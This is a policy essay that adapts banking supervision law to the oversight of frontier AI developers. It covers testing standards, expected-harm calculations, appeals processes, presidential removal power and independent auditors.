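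Technical standards are similarly limited. OpenAI says it draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and on the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both describe how an organisation should manage risk, but neither specifies how long to test a frontier model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former chief AI officials at two federal agencies, says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". It adds that no industry standards exist for turning a test result into a deployment decision.

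A supervisor could more easily defend its judgments about governance. Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between typical and best practice in governance, where the median score was 20% but a company that copied its best peers would have scored 75%. For risk analysis, the figures were 17% and 39%. The researchers suggest that companies have simply not adopted the risk officers, internal audits and board committees they could borrow from older industries, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. An examiner could therefore make a stronger case against a developer for having no internal audit than for setting its biological threshold too high. This is a problem for anyone copying the banking rules of 2026, which tell examiners to focus less on procedures and more on measurable harm.

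### What happens when everyone relaxes

A standard based on accepted practice weakens if the whole industry becomes less careful. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It rewrote that policy in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

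Smaller changes matter too. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI research progressing at, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, but changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues note that such changes might reflect lessons learned, but neither company gave clear reasons for them.

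Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that the model is safe.

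This is a reasonable argument for a company to make, but it also supports having a supervisor. An official who could hold every leading American developer to six weeks of testing would remove much of the competitive pressure to stop at five days, though foreign developers would remain outside the official's reach. Anthropic's policy accepts something close to this kind of supervision. It says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, partly because companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

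The invented developer would probably fail the test of prudence today, because it has departed from its own practice and its competitors' just as its models approach a dangerous threshold. It could answer that better software now does six weeks of work in five days. That might be true of the automated tests, so an examiner should ask what the developer left out rather than count days. Software is not an obvious substitute for the novice trial, and the developer's answer is weak if it has no other evidence about what novices can do with the model.

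The case would be harder if the competitors followed its example, because five days might be normal within a year. The OCC and FDIC can call even a widespread banking practice imprudent, and an AI supervisor would need the same power. But it would be enforcing its own view of prudence, without a long record of failures to support that view.

### Whose losses count?

Both banking definitions cover harm to the bank and the insurance fund, not to outsiders. Either would produce absurd results if copied into an AI law. If a new model helped someone start an epidemic, the deaths would count only through their effect on the developer's finances. A release that made the developer richer while endangering everyone else might not count as unsafe or unsound.

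An AI statute would therefore have to protect the public directly, which would remove a useful limit on the regulator. In *Gulf Federal*, the court could reject the regulator's theory about unfair contracts because the harm had to affect the lender's financial soundness. Almost anything a popular model does affects the public somehow, so if any social harm counted, an official could use a safety power against the political opinions in a chatbot's answers or the chatbot's effect on jobs.

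Legislators differ on which harms to cover. American state bills cover only mass casualties or huge damage, while the EU, as CSIS notes, also includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. The American approach seems better for a power to stop a model, because it keeps officials out of most arguments about speech and culture. It misses harms that are small for each person but enormous in total, so other laws would have to handle those.

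The statute should limit the size of the harm without listing its causes, because companies are poor at looking for dangers that nobody has named. Nine of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined got no credit for plans to find unknown risks. A law restricted to biological weapons and cyberattacks would also leave out unknown risks.

The supervisor would also have to decide how to treat a danger that other models already pose. Suppose five developers have each released a model that could help someone make a weapon, and an attacker needs only one. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would not reduce the danger. If the supervisor accepts this argument from all five, it will hold none of them responsible for a risk they created together.

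The companies' policies contain versions of this argument. Stelling and colleagues found clauses at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that let them take competitors' risks into account when judging their own. Anthropic's current policy constrains this somewhat. It commits the company to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, and requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when the comparison plays a major role in a decision. A supervisor could reasonably ignore the comparison with other developers under its authority, since it can order all of them to act. A foreign model that anyone can download is much harder to ignore, because blocking the American one may then have large drawbacks and prevent little harm.

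### How likely must the harm be?

Some made-up numbers show the difference between the two banking definitions. Say there is a 2% chance that the new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Five days of testing would miss this ability 60% of the time, and six weeks would miss it 10% of the time. If the tests miss it, there is a 5% chance that someone uses the model in an attack that kills a million people. With five days of testing, the chance of an attack is

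2% × 60% × 5% = 0.06%.

The table adds a twelve-week test, on the assumption that it would miss the ability 8% of the time.

| Length of testing | Chance of missing the ability | Chance of an attack | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | 60% | 0.06% | 600 |
| Six weeks | 10% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Twelve weeks | 8% | 0.008% | 80 |

The shorter test adds 500 expected deaths, but the attack is still unlikely. If the developer released 100 models this way, with the same risk each time, the chance of at least one attack would be only about 5.8%. A "likely" threshold would therefore prevent officials from acting against the rare catastrophes that are the main reason for supervising AI developers. Commenters made the same complaint about the banking rule, but an insurance fund can usually pay for a bank's failure.

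The word "likely" also gives developers a reason to test less. A developer that tests its model for six weeks may produce evidence that the model is dangerous, which an official can use against the developer. The official would have less evidence, and so a weaker case, if the developer had tested for only five days.

Developers' own policies often use a much lower trigger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to its governance framework, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This trigger concerns what a model can do, and harm requires several further steps. Still, it creates the right incentive by making thin testing count against a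 release.

Under Horne's "possible consequences" wording, an official could easily act against the five-day test, because an epidemic is possible and the risk is six times what it would be with normal testing, which is abnormal by any ordinary meaning of the word. But an epidemic is also possible after six weeks of testing, or twelve. An official could argue that almost any decision might lead to catastrophe, such as giving a model a longer memory or hiring one security engineer instead of two.

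Bank examiners can dismiss most such stories because they know from decades of loan losses what is normal. An AI supervisor could compare a developer with its few competitors and with its own past, but would have no long record of accidents to consult. The test of prudence would therefore be almost the only restraint on officials, and that test is itself unsettled.

### A middle wording

The banking rule contains some material for a compromise. Commenters proposed replacing "likely" with "reasonably foreseeable", or asking what would happen under plausible stress. The OCC and FDIC rejected both for formal enforcement, but their standard for a matter requiring attention (MRA) is close to the first. They also say that whether a cybersecurity weakness is an unsafe practice depends on both the severity and the likelihood of the harm. An AI statute could make that explicit:

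> A practice is unsafe if a prudent developer in the same position would not follow it, and if it creates a credible risk of severe harm to the public that the developer could reduce at a proportionate cost. The more severe the harm, the lower the probability officials must show. A risk is credible only if test results, incidents or expert analysis support the account of how the harm could occur.

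This resembles the negligence formula that the American judge Learned Hand applied in 1947, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. The statute would apply the same comparison before anyone was hurt.

In the invented case, the previous model's near miss makes the risk credible. Restoring the full six weeks would delay the release by 37 days. If each day costs the developer $20 million, and nobody else loses anything from the wait, the cost per expected death avoided is

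37 × $20 million ÷ 500 = $1.48 million.

American agencies often value a prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million when weighing regulations, so the six-week delay is worthwhile. Extending it to twelve weeks would cost another $840 million and prevent another 20 expected deaths, or $42 million per death. On these figures, officials could demand six weeks but not twelve. Under either banking definition, they would have no comparable reason to stop at six.

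The calculation is much less exact than it looks. If the chance that the model has the dangerous ability were 0.02% instead of 2%, the six-week test would avoid only five expected deaths, at a cost of $148 million each, and the developer would win the argument. No current test can reliably distinguish those two probabilities for a new model. Under this wording, officials and developers would argue about the right quantities, but they would still have to estimate them.

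Extreme harms are a further problem because they can make the sliding scale permit nearly as much as "possible consequences" did. Someone who sees a one-in-a-million chance that a model leads to human extinction can multiply it by eight billion people and get 8,000 expected deaths. If each life is valued at $10 million, that would justify a delay that costs $80 billion. The requirement of a credible risk is meant to prevent this, but experts disagree about extinction more than about almost anything else in the field, so a determined official could probably find an expert to support either side.

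The harm from a supervisor's intervention is also uncertain. Delaying a model may keep a useful medical tool from patients or leave defenders without software that finds security flaws. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and a supervisor would have to make the same comparison. Officials usually get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a cure that arrived late, so they may give the benefits too little weight.

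Requiring less proof for milder remedies is one way to reduce the damage from errors. Section 8 of the banking statute already uses different probabilities for different sanctions. Evidence that meets the middle wording could be enough for an official to require the missing trial with novices. An order that kept a model off the market for months should need stronger evidence, which the trial might supply.

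### No agreed level of risk

Regulators chose an acceptable level of risk for banks in their capital rules, but nobody has chosen one for AI. Even with a perfect estimate of the risk a developer poses, a supervisor would have no agreed level to compare it with.

In the example, six weeks of testing still leaves a 0.01% chance of an attack. If developers released ten such models a year, the chance of an attack would be about 0.1% a year, and the expected deaths would be 1,000 a year. A supervisor using the middle wording could decide whether further testing was worth the delay, but not whether the public should accept the remaining risk. If no affordable precaution would reduce that risk, the developer could apparently release the model under this wording.

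Companies haven't filled the gap. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined stated a tolerable risk as a combination of probability and severity. Under its governance framework, OpenAI does consider the scale and probability of harm when judging the risk that remains after safeguards. Its decision on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold also includes "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. That may be the best anyone can do at present, but a supervisor could not easily tell when OpenAI had broken its own standard.

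Supporters of supervision can reply that the lack of measurements strengthens the case for relying on judgment. If officials could measure the danger, legislators could write a limit and inspectors could check it. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of reactor core damage, and banks can estimate likely trading losses, yet both industries still have supervisors. An industry without such measures has an even greater need for people who can interpret incomplete evidence. Schuett and colleagues similarly recommend starting with principles while safety practices are immature. The Council on Foreign Relations essay points out that tests become too easy for new models and that systems change after officials certify them, so a fixed rule based on test scores would soon be out of date.

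The reply is a convincing argument against detailed rules but a weaker one for broad powers, because officials who exercise judgment still need something to compare a developer with. Bank examiners in the 1960s had few binding ratios, but they had seen many banks fail. AI supervisors would have fewer failures to learn from, and they could not wait to learn from a catastrophe.

They could start with comparisons that need no agreed level of risk. An official can establish that a developer is less careful than it was last year, less careful than its competitors, or less careful than its own framework promises. The five-day test falls short of both the developer's practice last year and its competitors' practice, and an official can see that without knowing whether the chance of an attack is 0.06% or 0.0006%. Such comparisons would not help if every developer were equally reckless. Legislators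 would then have to choose a level of risk, much as bank regulators eventually did with capital.

### No charter to lose

A supervisor also needs a way to make developers comply. Banks usually act on an examiner's private letter because they depend on charters, deposit insurance and merger approvals. A company needs no charter to train a frontier model, and no federal insurer covers its customers. If an official without statutory powers asked the invented developer to restore its six weeks of testing, the developer could refuse and release the model anyway.

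In June 2026 the federal government got its leverage from export controls. But those controls are about foreign access, so they had little connection to how carefully Anthropic or OpenAI had tested its models. Government contracts are another source of pressure, but they also have little connection to how carefully a developer tests its models.

Congress would have to create a better means of enforcement. A licence that a supervisor could suspend would be the closest match to a bank charter, but suspension is a drastic sanction, and the early Comptrollers' experience suggests that officials hesitate to use a power that would close a business. Fines, and orders to correct a particular practice, would be more useful day to day.

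Faster reviews could be a milder incentive to test thoroughly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed in July that developers submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Review would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. A supervisor could finish in ten days for a developer whose own tests had proved reliable, and take the full 30 for one that had tested for only five days. At $20 million a day, the shorter review would save the careful developer $400 million. But a developer that cut its testing by 37 days would still release 17 days sooner after the 20 extra days of review, so the incentive would help, but the supervisor would also need the power to order more testing.

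A supervisor has to use this leverage before a model is released, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. A bank supervisor can stop a bad lending practice after it starts and limit the losses, but once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, no order to the developer can get them back.

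## Which safeguards could keep AI supervisors from acting arbitrarily?

An official who can delay an AI model can use that threat to make demands that have little to do with safety. In banking, legislators, courts and the agencies themselves have added protections against such misuse. Some would transfer to AI fairly easily. Others depend on there being thousands of banks, or on an independence from the president that Congress can probably no longer grant.

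### Written reasons and a standard of proof

When the ECB decides against a bank, it attaches a table of the bank's objections and its own answers. A bank that still disagrees can go to the Administrative Board of Review, a panel of outside experts that has reviewed ECB supervisory decisions since 2014. According to the ECB's *Administrative Board of Review*, a summary of the panel's first ten years, the panel has repeatedly told the ECB to give adequate reasons. It expects fuller explanations for more intrusive measures, and for the most intrusive ones the ECB must explain the prudential need, not just cite the law.

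The EU's General Court annulled an ECB decision because the ECB had not examined the circumstances of the case. One country's law set a flat charge for banks that exceeded the limits on large exposures, and the ECB had treated the charge as automatic. The panel thought the ECB had to explain how the charge was proportionate, and the court took that opinion into account.

A similar duty would take an AI supervisor little time. An official might want the developer that cut its testing from six weeks to five days to run the trial with novices it had skipped. The official would have to write down what the developer left out, how harm could follow, and why a cheaper precaution wouldn't be enough. Someone who had already read the test logs could probably do that in a day.

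But officials can satisfy a duty to give reasons with boilerplate, so a statute should also set how much evidence they need for each remedy. A credible risk might be enough to require the trial. To keep a model off the market for months, officials might have to show that it has the dangerous ability, or that the developer refused tests that would determine whether it does.

Secrecy is the harder problem, because others could use a precise account of how someone got past a safeguard to do the same. Officials could give their full reasons to the developer and to reviewers with security clearance, and leave the technical details out of any other version.

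### Emergency orders that expire

A temporary order against a bank can last until the main case ends unless a court suspends it. AI models go out of date too quickly for an order to last that long. If a model earned $20 million a day, a mistaken order would cost its developer $900 million over the 45 days in the July FRONTIER Act. It would cost $60 million over the 72 hours that ARI's plan allows before officials must go to court.

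The shorter limit makes officials show their evidence to a judge almost immediately, but it may give them too little time to collect any. A judge could extend the order in steps, for two weeks if officials showed a credible danger and for longer only if they had test results. I wouldn't expect judges to overrule officials often in a claimed emergency. The main benefit would be making officials name a specific danger and defend it.

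Even urgent cases usually leave time for a short exchange. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the president can't fire a governor of the Federal Reserve without a minimum of process. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* quotes the Court as requiring "some explanation of the evidence at issue, some avenue for a response", and a deadline. The exchange can be entirely in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). An AI supervisor could offer a developer the same process within a day, or straight after the order if the danger couldn't wait. According to Anthropic's account of the June directive, officials gave it 90 minutes and no details.

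### Internal appeals

Since 1994 Congress has required each American banking agency to run an "independent" process for appeals against examiners' ratings and findings. Under the law, independence means only that the reviewer does not report, directly or indirectly, to the official who made the decision. At the Fed, staff from other Reserve Banks hear the first appeal. In February 2026 the OCC proposed that appeals go to a board of its chief examiner and two fixed-term appointees instead of to its ombudsman.

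The FDIC has gone furthest. It created a separate appeals office in January 2021 and abolished it in May 2022, before the office had considered any appeals. New guidelines in the Federal Register (2026) brought it back, and an FDIC (2026) letter announced on 4 August that it was fully operational. Three reviewers, recruited mainly from outside government, hear each case. At least one must have worked in bank supervision or examination, and at least one in the industry. They don't defer to the examiners, but the bank bears the burden of proof, and they can't depart from FDIC policy.

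The FDIC also lets banks appeal some findings that underlie a possible enforcement action, but the new right doesn't cover findings of unsafe or unsound practices, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC adds banker to regulatory appeals board in final rule*. This excludes the vaguest standard, where a second opinion would be most useful.

Few financial institutions appeal their regulators' decisions, and those that do rarely win. Credit Union Times' *NCUA's Appeals Process Unappealing* (2014) reports that credit unions filed 140 appeals with their regulator's regional offices from 2002 to 2012, about 13 a year, and that they "seldom win". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results*, by Lucas Beirne of the law firm Cravath, describes the same pattern at the banking agencies, with two exceptions. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Board overruled the Richmond Fed and let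 a bank count $8.4 million from a share sale as capital. In 2023 the FDIC reversed a finding that a bank had broken the rules on lending to insiders.

The ECB's panel has, or at least had, a better record for banks. The ECB's annual report for 2025 gives the panel's opinions by year, and the totals are as follows.

| What the panel proposed | 2014–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the decision | 14 | 10 |
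| Amend it or improve its reasons | 10 | 0 |
| Withdraw it, with or without a replacement | 2 | 0 |
| Reject the request as inadmissible | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 11 |

Overall the panel proposed a change in 12 of 44 opinions, or 27%, but in none since 2022. Up to then it had backed the ECB in 14 of 26 admissible cases. If each later case had the same odds, the chance that the ECB would win ten in a row is

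(14 ÷ 26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.2%,

so luck is a poor explanation. The ECB may have learned to write better decisions, the panel may have become more deferential, or banks may be bringing weaker cases. The panel's opinions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which.

An appeal to the panel is cheap. The ECB's *FAQs on the Administrative Board of Review* puts the charge for a bank that loses at €5,000, and a bank that wins can recover up to €50,000 of its costs. The panel's opinion doesn't bind the ECB, and a bank can go straight to court instead. The panel has two months to give its opinion, and the ECB takes about two more to issue a new decision. If an AI developer had to keep a model off the market for those four months, the wait would cost it

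120 × $20 million = $2.4 billion.

An appeals panel for AI would therefore have to decide within days whenever a release was on hold. It would also be hard to staff. The FDIC refused to bar reviewers who had once examined the bank that was appealing, partly because a ban would make panels harder to fill. There are only five or six leading AI developers, so most qualified reviewers would have worked for the company that was appealing, one of its rivals or the supervisor.

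### Are banks afraid to appeal?

Julie Hill's *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2014) found the appeals processes for American banks "sometimes dysfunctional and seldom used". According to Beirne, banks seldom appeal mainly because they believe appeals are futile and fear retaliation. An examiner has wide discretion over what to look at next and whether to cite a weakness, so a bank has reason to fear retaliation even if most examiners are fair.

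The OCC's view carries more weight than Beirne's, because Beirne's firm would benefit if more banks appealed. In its February proposal, the OCC worried that banks might see its process as unfair or fear that an appeal would damage their relationship with the agency. This suspicion about what banks believe doesn't establish how often examiners retaliate.

The ECB took 2,549 supervisory decisions in 2025, and its panel delivered five opinions. We can't conclude much from the low number of opinions alone, because nearly half of the decisions were about whether particular people were fit to run a bank, and many others gave banks permission for something they wanted to do.

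The 1994 law also requires safeguards against retaliation. Ombudsmen promise to contact banks after an appeal and ask whether examiners have treated them worse since. This helps only if banks that were nervous about appealing are willing to complain again.

An AI developer would have even more reason not to complain, since the same examiners might be reviewing its next model within months. Legislators could remove that choice by requiring an outside panel to review every order that delayed a release, along with a random tenth of the smaller findings. Examiners could then not treat a review as a sign that the developer had complained. However, this would create more work for a small staff and give more people access to secrets.

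### Publishing what supervisors find

Hill also recommended that regulators publish details of each appeal decision. The FDIC published its 2023 ruling on insider lending without naming the bank. The ECB panel's ten-year summary explains the panel's general reasoning and identifies cases that later went to court.

Removing the name from a finding can hide which of thousands of banks it concerns, but it would not hide the developer when there are only six. Anyone who follows the industry would recognise a finding about a model that was three weeks late in March. The security problem is worse. The Council on Foreign Relations essay observes that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas an AI evaluator would quickly produce such information and become a prime target for spies.

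A supervisor could wait until the developer has fixed the weakness, then publish its demand and the reason for it but leave out the technical method. For example, it could announce that a developer must repeat the novice trial if its previous model came close to a biological threshold. This would show other developers what the supervisor expects while revealing almost nothing to attackers.

### Reviews after failures

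When a bank failure costs the insurance fund a large sum, the responsible agency's inspector general must review how the agency supervised the bank. These reviews can be candid, as they were for Silicon Valley Bank, and they sometimes lead to reform. Beirne notes that the Fed overhauled its appeals process after an inspector general reviewed the failure of Waccamaw Bank, which had won the 2012 appeal. But examiners were slow again at Silicon Valley Bank, despite the inspector general's 2011 warning about slow examiners.

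These reviews also focus mainly on leniency. They follow bank failures, but no comparable review takes place when an examiner wrongly talks a bank out of a lawful business. An AI statute should require an outside review after a serious accident and after any emergency order that a court overturns or officials withdraw. A review of the June directive could have established what analysis officials did before issuing it.

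The review would happen afterward, so it wouldn't slow anyone down, but the reviewers would need to see secret files. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, might be a better reviewer than an inspector general inside the supervisor's own department.

### Turning repeated demands into rules

A statute could also limit how often a supervisor makes the same demand in private. For example, after making a demand of three developers, the supervisor would have to propose it as a public rule within a year or drop it. Developers could then comment on the proposal, and new companies would know about the requirement in advance.

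Rulemaking is slow. The OCC and FDIC's new definition of an unsafe or unsound practice took effect about 13 months after it was proposed, and AI testing methods can change completely in that time. Supervisors would need to be able to enforce their demands until a rule takes effect. A detailed rule would also invite evasion, so it would be safer for the rule to state only the goal and leave the testing method to supervisors.

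### What *Trump v. Slaughter* left of agency independence

Procedures like these help less if the agency's head wants to punish a company or has orders to. Congress usually dealt with this by giving power to a commission whose members the president could fire only for a good reason.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to fire the officials who exercise it so that they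 answer to him and he answers to the public. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court counted all of that as executive power.

An AI commission that wrote standards or blocked models would do the same kind of work. Congress probably can't protect its members from removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision probably rules out an independent commission, the obvious alternative to the three main bills in Congress. It makes little difference to the bills themselves, which rely on the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president could already remove at will.

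Bank supervision has also lost some protection. Gargano (2026), in *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump*, reports that the Supreme Court's decision directly affects the FDIC. In *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill* (2026), the FDIC's chairman says he wants the new appeals office to be "independent, apolitical, and consistent". But the office reports to the chairman's office, and the president can now presumably fire the chairman at will.

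The Federal Reserve is the exception. In *Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court upheld the rule that the president needs cause to remove a Fed governor. It reasoned that the founders had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States out of politics to protect the currency, and that the Fed follows that tradition.

Congress could not extend this protection to AI supervision simply by giving the job to the Fed. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026), the Court said that Congress may not assign the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Justice Barrett, dissenting, asked whether all of the Fed's existing regulatory powers were closely enough connected to monetary policy, and the majority left the question open. Bank supervision is more closely connected to monetary policy than AI supervision is, since bank failures disrupt lending and payments,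 but even the Fed's independence as a bank supervisor is no longer certain.

Congress can still control how an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, so rules requiring them to give reasons and evidence and meet deadlines should survive. Congress could also require a minimum number of members or votes before an agency can act. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes, a president who fired two members could not use the other three against a company, but could stop the commission from doing anything. That would block every new model if developers needed the commission's approval for a release, and let dangerous models go ahead unchecked if they didn't.

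The Court didn't decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials and civil servants, a group that would include most examiners. In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known the president would control them. Paul, Weiss expects this to encourage challenges to broad delegations, and an open-ended AI standard would be an attractive target.

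The majority reasonably argued that freedom from the president often makes an agency more subservient to Congress. In 2006, members of Congress from both parties pressed bank supervisors to go easy on commercial property lending. But a president can do more than apply pressure, and the power to fire an AI supervisor would make it easier for a president to repeat the retaliation that a federal judge found in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

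### Standards and auditors instead of an agency

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis concludes from *Slaughter* that the United States shouldn't create an AI agency. He points out that every leading proposal ultimately relies on a federal official whom the president can fire. Developers have already built much of what a regulator would ask for. They publish safety frameworks, let outsiders test some models before release, and run internal reviews. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras.

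He thinks they lack an independent check that they did what they said. He wants a written standard for frontier developers and a corps of auditors to verify compliance, with accounting as the model. Accountants set up an international standards committee in 1973, which was "a club" for a quarter of a century. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. A new board took over in 2001. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

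This is the best answer so far to the problem of presidential control, because the White House could not rewrite the standard or fire the auditors. But private bodies have their own conflicts of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations essay compares developers that fund their evaluators to the companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. It proposes using money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, with developers paying only for shared testing tools. The accounting reforms of 2001 partly address these conflicts for the people who write the standard, but do less for auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest on developers' own tests or on assessors the developers choose.

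Access is also a problem because outside testers currently see only what a developer decides to show them, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. An auditor can't compel a developer to hand over logs unless a law or contract gives the auditor that right.

Above all, an auditor can't stop a release. Accounting standards have force because securities regulators require them, and by Gadinis's own account the standards board became independent only because the SEC insisted. An AI auditor could report that a developer had skipped its novice trial, and the developer could still release the model. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a role for self-regulatory bodies in AI, but only as one part of the system.

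Congress could combine the two by making a clean audit a condition of release. After *Slaughter*, the official who enforced that condition would still answer to the president. But a president who wanted to punish a developer would have to explain why its model was blocked after passing the audit, and one who wanted to favour a developer would have to publicly overrule a failed audit.
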